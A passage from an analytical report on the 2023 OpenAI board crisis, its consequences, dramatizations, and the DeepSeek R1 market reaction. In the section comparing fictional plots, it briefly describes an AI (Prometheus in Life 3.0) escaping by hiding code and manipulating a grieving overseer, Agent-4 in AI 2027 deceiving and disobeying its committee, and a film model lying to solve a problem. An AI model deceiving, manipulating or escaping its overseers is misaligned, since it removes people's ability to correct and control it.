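Sutskever discussed his concerns with the three independent directors: McCauley, Helen Toner of Georgetown University, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for supporting screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page document that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it only to those three, as a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions if he heard about them. Sutskever also wrote a memo criticizing Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chairman.

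### From Friday to Wednesday

On Friday the four directors voted unanimously to dismiss Altman. They said publicly that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and predicted "a seamless transition". They also removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay at the company, but he resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) lists three others who left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

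Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley recalled hearing that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees about an "evil coup".

Over the next few days, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. Her answer angered many employees, but it follows from OpenAI's structure. The board's duty was to humanity, so a director could in principle prefer no OpenAI to one that made AGI more dangerous. Sutskever could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but didn't think these were extreme enough.

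On Saturday or Sunday the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI employees had founded. Under the proposal, Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever remembered a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of Anthropic's founders, who were excited about the idea but raised practical difficulties. The talks ended very soon after they began. Sutskever was very unhappy about the proposal, but he recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all.

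In a post quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, Toner denied that she had made the call happen and disagreed that the other directors supported a merger. Sutskever had testified that he didn't know whether Toner or Anthropic made the first contact.

Talks about Altman's return failed on Sunday, and that night Sutskever told staff that Altman wouldn't be coming back, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Microsoft then announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman, and offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff.

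On Monday employees circulated a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. About 500 people signed at first. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) put the number above 700 by the afternoon, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put it at 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, by the end of the day. The Associated Press, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), couldn't independently confirm that every signature came from an employee, but nobody seriously disputes that the great majority signed.

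Sutskever signed too, threatening to quit unless the board he sat on resigned. He later explained that he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called his reversal "a Hail Mary". D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were now the only board members still holding out.

On Tuesday Altman negotiated his return while texting with Microsoft's leaders about possible new directors. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* describes the thread, which became an exhibit at the trial. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, firmly opposed Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, later acknowledged objecting to her and one other candidate because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors.

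By evening Altman was proposing a board of three: Bret Taylor, a technology executive; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Altman would return as chief executive but not sit on the board. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought Summers was too risky. Altman replied, "it's bullshit but i want to save this", and asked whether they could live with it. OpenAI announced an agreement on those terms late that night in San Francisco, already Wednesday on the East Coast. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

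### How far to trust the testimony

Much of this evidence exists because Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft, claiming they had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose. At the trial in Oakland in April and May 2026, his lawyers used the dismissal to attack Altman's credibility, so the jury heard a lot about it.

Toner testified that there was no single cause for Altman's firing. The directors were worried about "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and resistance to oversight, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. McCauley said the board had real doubts that it could trust what he told them. Murati said he told different people opposite things. Musk's lawyer put it to Altman that these three and Sutskever had all testified that he lied to, misled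 or deceived them. Altman answered that he wasn't aware of what they had said but disagreed, The Mendocino Voice reports.

The four witnesses' accounts were not independent. Sutskever got most or all of his screenshots from Murati, and Toner and McCauley read his document before they voted. Sutskever also didn't check Murati's stories with several of the people involved. For example, he wrote that the start-up incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He got this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive. Asked why he hadn't spoken to the people he named, Sutskever said it hadn't occurred to him, and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

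But they also had their own dealings with Altman, and there is some evidence of earlier friction. Shivon Zilis, who left the board in 2023, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about ChatGPT being released without any communication with it. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) notes that Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she is hardly a neutral witness.

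Among the other witnesses, Sutskever and Murati now run their own AI companies, which might benefit if OpenAI stumbled. But Sutskever also owned a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion at the time of the trial, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). That gave him a strong financial reason not to damage the company, which makes his criticism of Altman somewhat more credible.

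Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI didn't settle any of this. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued after the three-year limit for his claims. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the claims as untimely (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The court made no finding on the merits. Even a full ruling would have mainly addressed whether OpenAI broke its obligations as a charity, and would not have had to decide whether Altman misled his directors in 2023.

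The testimony is therefore good evidence of what the directors believed and why they acted, but weaker evidence that their accusations were true. An outsider can understand how the five days went without deciding whether they were true.

### Who could block whom

| | Could do | Could not do |
|---|---|---|
| The directors | dismiss Altman, appoint a successor, refuse to resign | keep the staff, the capital or the computing power |
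| Employees | leave together | vote on the chief executive or the board |
| Microsoft | hire the staff and keep using technology it had licensed | appoint or remove a director |
| Altman | join Microsoft, or refuse to return on bad terms | reinstate himself |

The directors could have stayed in office indefinitely, and nobody had a legal way to force them out that week. The employees' letter could only ask them to resign and threaten that staff would leave if they didn't. Microsoft's offer to hire the staff made that threat believable, because employees could leave together and still have salaries and access to some of the world's largest computers. Many employees also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion.

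The offer also changed the directors' options. On Friday they could hope for OpenAI without Altman. By Monday, if he did not return, he and most of the staff would probably continue the same work inside Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have no authority over them. A director who distrusted Altman and cared only about the safety of AGI had good reason to prefer taking him back under a new board. Toner's argument that destroying OpenAI could serve the mission is much less persuasive if the same people would keep developing the technology elsewhere.

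Still, the directors' legal power let them bargain over the terms of Altman's return until the end, because he needed their agreement to come back. D'Angelo kept his board seat, Altman and Brockman lost theirs, and the new board set up a committee to investigate the dismissal.

Microsoft had limited influence over the new board. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion about candidates and that the board could have ignored Nadella's suggestions. Smith objected to Summers, who joined the board anyway. But Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, later became a director. As an investor, Microsoft had no formal say over the board, but it was helping to vet its members, which is roughly what OpenAI's structure was supposed to prevent.

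### Where another outcome was possible

There is strong evidence that the dismissal itself could have failed. The board had six members, so all four votes against Altman were needed for a majority, and the coalition was fragile. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed it with Altman and at one point supported removing her from the board. Removing her alone would have left three potential votes against Altman on a board of five, still enough to dismiss him. If an ally of Altman had replaced her, the vote would probably have been a 3–3 tie.

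The dismissal might also have lasted if the directors had prepared better. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. Nadella called it "amateur city" and said he never got a specific explanation. These accounts are good evidence of poor preparation, but only weak evidence that better preparation would have changed the outcome. Murati had supplied most of the screenshots and knew the accusations better than almost anyone, yet she still wanted Altman to stay. She pressed the directors for a fuller justification because, she testified, OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". If the accusations didn't persuade her that he had to go, a more detailed announcement probably wouldn't have persuaded 700 of her colleagues.

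The merger with Anthropic is the most dramatic alternative and probably the least likely. There is strong evidence that the talks happened. Sutskever confirmed them in his deposition and at trial, and Toner's denial concerns her own role and the directors' views, not the call itself. But there is hardly any evidence that the companies came close to a deal, and Sutskever couldn't say what the practical obstacles were. Even if the boards had agreed, employees who were ready to leave over Altman's dismissal would have had to accept managers from a competitor, and Microsoft would surely have objected.

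A mass move to Microsoft was much closer to happening. The offer was public, nearly all the staff had signed the letter, and fear of the company's collapse was enough to make Sutskever change sides. Signing was easy, and some signatories would no doubt have stayed or gone to other laboratories. But if the three remaining directors had held out for another week or two, OpenAI would very likely have lost a large part of its staff. The evidence for this is only moderately strong because it rests on threats rather than actions.

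By then, the directors probably could no longer get what they had wanted on Friday, an intact OpenAI under a new chief executive. On Tuesday, it was still undecided who would join the new board. The evidence for this is very strong, because the text messages show people proposing and rejecting names that day. A different compromise that evening could have left OpenAI with the same chief executive but different people supervising him.

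## What the OpenAI crisis changed, and how it compares with fictional plots

Sam Altman ran OpenAI before the crisis and still ran it three years later, so any lasting effects must be in what changed around him. For each effect, we can ask whether it would have happened anyway.

### The new board and its investigation

OpenAI confirmed Altman's return on 29 November 2023, with Bret Taylor as chair of the new three-member board. Microsoft got a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024 while competition authorities were looking into the partnership. Taylor and Summers formed a committee to oversee an outside investigation and had hired the law firm WilmerHale by 8 December.

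The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published on 8 March 2024, the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm found that the directors had been entitled to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting him respond.

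Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, so they weren't neutral overseers. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes that OpenAI didn't publish the investigation report, which makes the summary hard to check. The summary isn't a whitewash, though, because it found that the old board's public statement had accurately described its reasons, and Taylor said the directors had acted in good faith.

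The summary separates trust from safety more sharply than the directors did. In May 2024 Helen Toner said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A director could lose confidence in him over that without thinking any particular product was dangerous.

Altman rejoined the board when the investigation ended, along with three new directors. The crisis clearly caused this change in membership, which has lasted. Three of the four people who had been willing to dismiss Altman lost their seats. Greg Brockman, whom they had removed as chairman, was running OpenAI's daily operations by August 2026, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that draws on reporting by The Verge.

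### Superalignment and the departures

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, a safety researcher formerly at DeepMind. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

Both men resigned in mid-May 2024. Within days, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for quite some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had come second to products. He joined Anthropic two weeks later.

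Sutskever probably wouldn't have left when he did without the crisis. He had told Altman about the firing, then lost his own board seat. When Altman returned, his message to staff said only that they were discussing how Sutskever could continue his work at OpenAI.

The end of the team is harder to attribute to the crisis. The team lost its most senior advocate, which must have weakened it. But *Fortune* reported that it never received the promised computing power, and in October 2024 OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team, which neither man led. Safety research would have competed with products for the same chips even without a boardroom fight. The crisis probably brought the team's end forward, perhaps by about a year.

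OpenAI had also lost safety-minded researchers before, when Dario Amodei and several colleagues left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine's account of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, reports that after OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft, some of Amodei's team thought Microsoft had received more access to the technology than Altman had told them. Complaints about Altman's candour and about commercial pressure therefore go back at least four years before his dismissal.

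Mira Murati left in September 2024, ten months after she helped bring Altman back. She said she wanted time for her own exploration. Her doubts about Altman's leadership began before the five-day crisis, so there is little reason to think the crisis caused her to leave.

Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and said the company would release no product before building a safe superintelligence. Investors valued it at $32 billion the following April. Murati launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025, and its first funding round raised about $2 billion. The crisis fairly likely led to Sutskever's company, but Murati's might well have appeared anyway, because investors at the time were eager to fund almost any famous AI researcher. Neither company had become a leading laboratory by late 2026.

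### Microsoft and the restructuring

Microsoft reduced its dependence on OpenAI in several ways. It announced a partnership with the French company Mistral in February 2024. In March it hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and most of the staff of his start-up Inflection. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

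Microsoft was already diversifying in AI before the crisis of November 2023. It had become Meta's preferred partner for the Llama 2 models in July 2023, and it presented its own AI chip two days before the dismissal. The crisis probably made diversifying more urgent, but the later deals, which look like a reaction to it, also have ordinary commercial explanations. OpenAI wanted more computing power than Microsoft alone would supply, and some of Microsoft's customers wanted Anthropic's models.

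The restructuring took longer. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Under that plan, the nonprofit would have lost control of the business. Former employees and others objected, and in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in charge. It completed the conversion on 28 October 2025.

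The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of OpenAI and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. At the end of 2025, its holdings were worth about $167 billion, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). The foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025.

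OpenAI restructured mainly for financial reasons. The old structure capped investors' returns, and those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if OpenAI didn't convert within two years. The crisis was another reason, because investors had seen that four people could endanger an $86 billion company over a weekend.

The crisis also removed the directors most likely to resist. If Toner, Tasha McCauley and Sutskever had still been on the board in 2024, Altman would have needed to persuade or outvote them before proposing to end the nonprofit's control. I doubt they could have stopped some kind of conversion, given how much capital OpenAI wanted, but they could have bargained over the terms. Instead, much of the effective resistance came from two state attorneys general, who have legal authority over charities and whose decisions employees can't undo by threatening to leave.

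### What stayed on course

The planned sale of employees' shares went ahead at a valuation of about $86 billion. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024 and at $1,250 billion in November 2026, according to HotNews' *Confesiunea rară a lui Sam Altman*. Any discount investors demanded for bad governance is too small to detect among increases of that size.

Product releases hardly slowed either, though there were too few for a statistical test. OpenAI did postpone its store for customised chatbots from November 2023 to January 2024. It had released GPT-4 Turbo eleven days before the dismissal, and it followed with GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, that September.

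Altman wrote to staff on his return that OpenAI hadn't lost a single employee or customer. He was writing to raise morale, and *The Information* had reported that more than a hundred customers contacted Anthropic during the crisis. Those customers didn't necessarily switch, though, and OpenAI's revenue kept growing.

Anthropic later gained on OpenAI. Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, estimated that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in business use of language models by mid-2025. Anthropic's strength in programming explains this much better than a boardroom dispute nearly two years earlier does. Leike and a few other former OpenAI researchers may have helped, but nobody can measure how much.

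### Did the crisis change the balance of power or reveal it?

On one reading, the crisis mattered greatly because it ended the belief that a nonprofit board could restrain a leading laboratory. Altman himself had pointed to the board as a safeguard in June 2023, when he told an audience that it could fire him and that this was important. The board fired him five months later but could not prevent his return.

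Toner and McCauley drew on the crisis to argue in *The Economist* in May 2024 that AI companies couldn't be trusted to govern themselves and that governments had to regulate them. Toner still thinks the dismissal was right. When asked in November 2026 whether she would do it again, she answered "of course", according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She added that we are in quite a bad position if our hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy.

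The other reading is that the crisis only revealed who already held power. OpenAI already depended on Microsoft and on employees who could easily leave. The directors had no more power on the Thursday before the dismissal than on the following Wednesday, but they didn't know it yet. The vote therefore resembles the training run in the "Plateau" scenario, which reveals an existing technical ceiling.

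These readings are largely compatible, since one is mainly about beliefs and the other about power. They differ on what would have happened if the directors had never voted. If the board's authority was real until somebody tested it, the board might have kept some influence over Altman for years, because he couldn't be sure how a fight would end. But if that authority was already an illusion, he would have got his way in any serious dispute.

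I find the second reading more convincing about the company's course. Fundraising, releases and the search for a more conventional structure all continued in the same direction. By the directors' own account, the threat of dismissal hadn't made Altman candid with them, so it can't have been a very effective restraint. But the same vote might have succeeded in 2019, when OpenAI had only about a hundred employees and ChatGPT didn't exist. The board lost its power gradually over the next four years, and nobody can put a date on the loss.

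The claim about beliefs also needs qualification. Anthropic's founders chose not to set up a nonprofit in 2021, so some people close to OpenAI doubted its model well before the crisis. The hope that a special board can restrain a company has also survived. Anthropic still has a trust, announced in September 2023, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can elect directors. OpenAI's foundation formally has a similar power. The crisis damaged the assumption that such a power is enough by itself.

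Altman now makes the general argument for restraint himself. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that in September 2026 he named two ways AI progress could go very badly, one of which was power concentrating in a single person or company.

### The crisis on stage and screen

Writers have dramatized the five days on stage and in film. Matthew Gasda's play *Doomers* (2025) turns them into two long conversations, one between a fired chief executive and his allies and one among the directors. The film *Artificial*, directed by Luca Guadagnino, premiered at the New York Film Festival on 5 October 2026. Amazon had dropped the film shortly before completion, around the time it announced a partnership with OpenAI reportedly worth $50 billion, according to Eastern Eye's *Andrew Garfield’s 'Artificial' about Sam Altman and OpenAI praised*. Amazon said another studio would serve the film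 better, and the independent distributor Neon took it on.

*Artificial* starts in 2003, when the 17-year-old Sutskever visits Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, in Toronto, and ends with the crisis. Infobae's *Primeras críticas de ‘Artificial’, la película de Luca Guadagnino sobre OpenIA* (2026) describes a conflict between Sutskever, who wants tests and caution, and Altman, who thinks a company has to be first to survive. Sutskever loses faith when one of OpenAI's models lies to solve a problem.

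Sutskever's memo accused Altman of lying, not a model, though the change makes good drama. The film also presents the dismissal as a dispute about dangerous technology, which WilmerHale said it was not. According to Infobae's *El lado oculto de OpenAI llega a la gran pantalla* (2025), the screenwriter, Simon Rich, admits taking some dramatic liberties but considers the script the most accurate account of what happened to the world.

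The film ends with the crisis, and so presents twenty years of research as leading up to it. The slower consequences, such as the departures of 2024 and the negotiations with state officials, come after the ending. The Daily Beast's *Trumpy Billionaire Tried to Kill This Movie* calls the film a cautionary tale and a tragedy, genres that depend on a decisive moment more than history does.

### The Omega Team and the committee

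In fictional stories about AI, a few people often have much more control than OpenAI's directors had. The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, opens his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with one of the best known. In it, a small group called the Omega Team works inside a large technology company whose chief executive shares the group's dream of building general AI. The team secretly builds Prometheus, a system that is especially good at programming AI systems.

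The team starts Prometheus on a Friday morning, and it redesigns itself several times before nightfall. It then earns money by doing small online jobs through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The team considers selling computer games but fears that Prometheus could hide code in them and escape, and so produces animated films instead. The profits pay for new companies that sell Prometheus's inventions. Later the team buys news channels, wins the public's trust and backs politicians who suit its plans. The team eventually controls a world government, and most people never learn that an AI was behind it.

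Here is how OpenAI's board compares with the Omega Team and with the committee in *AI 2027* that votes on whether to keep using Agent-4:

| | OpenAI's board | Omega Team | *AI 2027* committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | four of six directors | a small team and its chief executive | ten officials and company leaders |
| What they know | screenshots and executives' complaints | what Prometheus can do, which outsiders don't | inconclusive signs that Agent-4 is deceiving them |
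| Do others obey? | nearly all the staff refuse | few people know there is anything to refuse | people mostly do, Agent-4 may not |
| Can they reverse it? | yes, within five days | at first, but the rest of the world can't later | a slowdown yes, a takeover by AI no |
| First effects | within hours | within a day | within weeks or months |

All three groups are small and act on private information. The main difference is obedience, because the directors' decision could work only if the staff came to work on Monday, and each employee's choice depended on what the others were likely to do. *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, a commentary on an interview with Toner, relays her complaint that the staff backed Altman after hearing of only two options, his return with complete control or the destruction of OpenAI.

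Murati's position shows how unsettled this was. In June 2026 she credited her quick action with keeping OpenAI together. *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese report on her remarks, describes testimony in which Toner said that Murati had been waiting to see which side would prevail, without realising that the outcome depended on her.

The Omega Team doesn't have this problem, because Prometheus does most of the work and has no colleagues who could resign. The team's weak point is that Prometheus might disobey. Later in the book, Tegmark imagines ways Prometheus could escape, including by manipulating a team member who is grieving for his wife.

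The committee in *AI 2027* is somewhere in between. Human employees still matter at OpenBrain, and their protests save the chief executive's job, much as they did at OpenAI. But by September 2027 they can barely follow the research, and *AI 2027* compares their relationship with the AI systems to the board of directors' relationship with OpenBrain. If people no longer do the work, a letter threatening to leave loses most of its force. The scenario's summary warns that a ruler with fully loyal AI systems could ignore the law, the public and even former allies.

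The decision-makers' incentives differ too. OpenAI's independent directors held no shares in the company, so they risked mainly their seats and reputations. In *AI 2027*, the officials and executives who could slow the research down would lose a lot of power if they did. That makes a vote to slow down harder to get than the committee's close result suggests, although it would be easier to enforce if the committee controlled the computers.

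Rodriguez and Cox describe the plan in *AI 2040: Plan A* as spreading power over AI widely and keeping the whole process reversible. OpenAI had a little of both in 2023, because the directors, the staff and Microsoft each held some power and the chief executive's dismissal was easy to reverse. In that case, these features protected him from the directors, whose job was to supervise him.

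## DeepSeek R1 and the markets

The reaction to DeepSeek's R1 involved anyone who owned American technology shares, a far larger group than the fewer than a thousand people involved in the OpenAI crisis. On Monday 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia lost $589 billion of its market value, a record for one day. Investors feared that AI developers would soon need far fewer chips. Nvidia's quarterly sales have almost tripled since then.

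### What DeepSeek released and what it cost

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund in 2023. It released its V2 model in May 2024, V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. V2 had already used two of the techniques that keep V3's costs down. One, a "mixture of experts", divides the network into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), so V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. The other compresses what the model stores about the text it has read so far.

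R1 is V3's base model with extra training in reasoning. The model attempts problems with known answers, and the training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI had trained its o1 model in a similar way but kept the details secret, while DeepSeek published its method along with the weights. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper, reports that R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition for school pupils, compared with 79.2% for o1. R1 did worse on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%) and much worse on short factual ones (30.1% against 47.0%). Developers paid $2.19 per million tokens of R1's output and $60 for o1's, about 27 times as much.

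People often confuse two figures for the training cost:

- **$5.576 million** is for V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) multiplies 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It states that this covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments.
- **$294,000** is for the reinforcement-learning stage that turned V3's base model into R1. It covers 147,000 chip-hours at the same rent, of which 101,000 went on an experimental version called R1-Zero. It leaves out the base model and some trials on a smaller model. DeepSeek published this figure only in September 2025, so it can't have contributed to the crash.

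Neither figure includes salaries or the purchase price of the chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on another open model, shows how quickly the cost of experiments adds up. To choose one setting for one stage of training, its developers ran four versions on 256 chips each for 36 hours. At $2 an hour per chip, that comes to about $74,000, a quarter of what DeepSeek reported for the whole reinforcement-learning stage.

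The V3 figure is nevertheless plausible for what it claims to measure. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Over the 2.664 million GPU hours of the main training stage, this is about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, or roughly 35% of an H800's maximum at ordinary precision. That is a normal rate for a well-run laboratory. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) separately estimates 2.5 million GPU hours and concludes that DeepSeek still followed the known relationships between computing power, data and model size.

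Comparisons with American models are less reliable. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) repeats a claim that V3 cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 30 million chip-hours, which at $2 an hour would cost $60 million, about eleven times as much as V3. Stanford's AI Index estimates the same Llama model's cost at $170 million, or thirty times V3's, presumably because it uses a higher price for computing. A saving of 90% is still impressive, but much of the gap in the larger comparisons comes from how the costs are counted.

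### Why the market waited a week

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, when American stock exchanges were closed for a public holiday. Over the next three days Nvidia's shares rose by about 7%, helped by the announcement of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. The shares then fell 3% on Friday 24 January and 17% the following Monday. Anyone running an event study with a two-day window starting at R1's release would therefore have concluded that R1 was good for Nvidia.

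The best account of market reactions to DeepSeek is *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, by the Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026). He attributes the delay in the reaction to the time it took for outside analyses and data on R1's popularity to circulate. Over the weekend, more than a million people downloaded DeepSeek's app, which overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's download chart.

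Understanding AI, a newsletter, doubted that week that DeepSeek had caused the sell-off. It noted that DeepSeek had used Nvidia's chips and that a week is a long time for Wall Street to ignore important news. V3's cost had been public for a month. The newsletter suggested that someone had told traders about President Trump's plan for tariffs on Taiwanese chips, which he announced later on Monday. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, fell 12% that day, and chip shares didn't crash again after the announcement. The newsletter acknowledged that it couldn't prove its theory.

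The pattern of losses fits DeepSeek better than tariffs. Shares in power companies fell sharply, which makes sense if investors expected fewer data centres but not if they expected more expensive chips. Apple, which relies heavily on TSMC, rose by about 3%. Meta rose 1.9% and Amazon 0.2%, although both buy huge numbers of chips and would have paid the tariffs. Nvidia also recovered 9% on Tuesday, when the tariff plan was public and still in place. A leak may have added to the selling, but the app's sudden popularity is a more convincing trigger, because it made investors notice a cost estimate that had been available since December.

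### Nvidia's abnormal return

Nvidia's shares usually move more than the market, so a β of 2 is a reasonable assumption. With α close to zero and the S&P 500 down 1.5%, the abnormal return on 27 January was:

−17.0% − (2 × −1.5%) = −14.0%

Nvidia's abnormal return would be −14.75% with a β of 1.5 and −13.25% with a β of 2.5, so the choice of β makes little difference. If Nvidia's abnormal returns have a standard deviation of about 3% on ordinary days, this abnormal fall was more than four standard deviations.

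The S&P 500 is a poor baseline, though, because Nvidia made up roughly 6.5% of it. Nvidia's own fall took about 1.1 percentage points off the index (0.065 × 17), leaving only 0.4 points for all the other companies. Measured against those companies, with the same β, Nvidia's abnormal return was about −16%. Most of the remaining 0.4 points came from Broadcom, another chip company, which also fell 17%, and the rest of the index was roughly flat on average. Nearly all of the $589 billion in market value that Nvidia lost that Monday was therefore specific to AI hardware, not part of a wider market fall.

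### The comparison with Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released a model called Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights. Like R1, it came close to the best American models. Unlike R1, it wasn't especially cheap. Running a standard set of tests cost $2,437 with K3, 29% less than with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but almost four times as much as with xAI's Grok 4.5. Taboga compares share prices around the two releases:

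| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Semiconductor index (SOX) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | no listed shares | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | no listed shares | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount, but different companies lost the most. Taboga suggests that investors learned something from R1 about the cost of producing AI, which hurt companies that sell computing power. With K3, they learned that there was one more supplier at the existing price, which hurt Chinese laboratories that sell similar models and little else. Zhipu had made the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 appeared. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also develop models, but they have other large businesses and their shares hardly fell.

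This is a sensible interpretation, but Taboga warns that his figures don't measure the causal effects of the releases. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip shares generally and the conflict between the United States and Iran was escalating. He doesn't treat the falls as upper bounds on the effects either, because other news could have offset part of an effect as well as added to it.

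The comparison has two further weaknesses. He measures from the close on the first date to the close on the last, so the R1 window contains one trading day and the K3 window two. And MiniMax and Zhipu only went public in January 2026, so nobody knows whether R1 would have hurt them as badly. The contrast for Nvidia is more reliable. With a β of 2, its abnormal return around K3 was only −1.6% over two days, well within its normal range.

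### Studies of many releases

Björkegren compares 23 open-weight releases with 24 closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. An earlier study by Andrews and Farboodi covered mostly closed models and found a large cumulative fall in yields. Björkegren found no meaningful difference between Chinese and other open models, and his results for shares were too noisy to support a firm conclusion.

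Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, ranked companies by how closely their share prices followed growth in AI use. Around the release of new models from the leading developers, the most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed by 1.7% over five days, or 0.9% after adjusting for other factors that affect returns. Other releases had weaker effects. A typical release produces a gap of a percent or two, usually in favour of companies exposed to AI, so the market reaction to R1 was far from typical.

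By early January 2026, DeepSeek had issued seven more model updates without causing another crash, according to Patria.cz's *Před rokem DeepSeek šokoval svět AI*, a Czech summary of a CNBC report. Analysts said these updates were improvements to V3 and R1, and that the original surprise was a Chinese laboratory matching American ones when investors had thought it was nine to twelve months behind. In *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026) tracked posts on the social network about five families of models. R1 caused the largest spike, but posts about DeepSeek then fell to a low, steady level.

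### What happened to demand for chips

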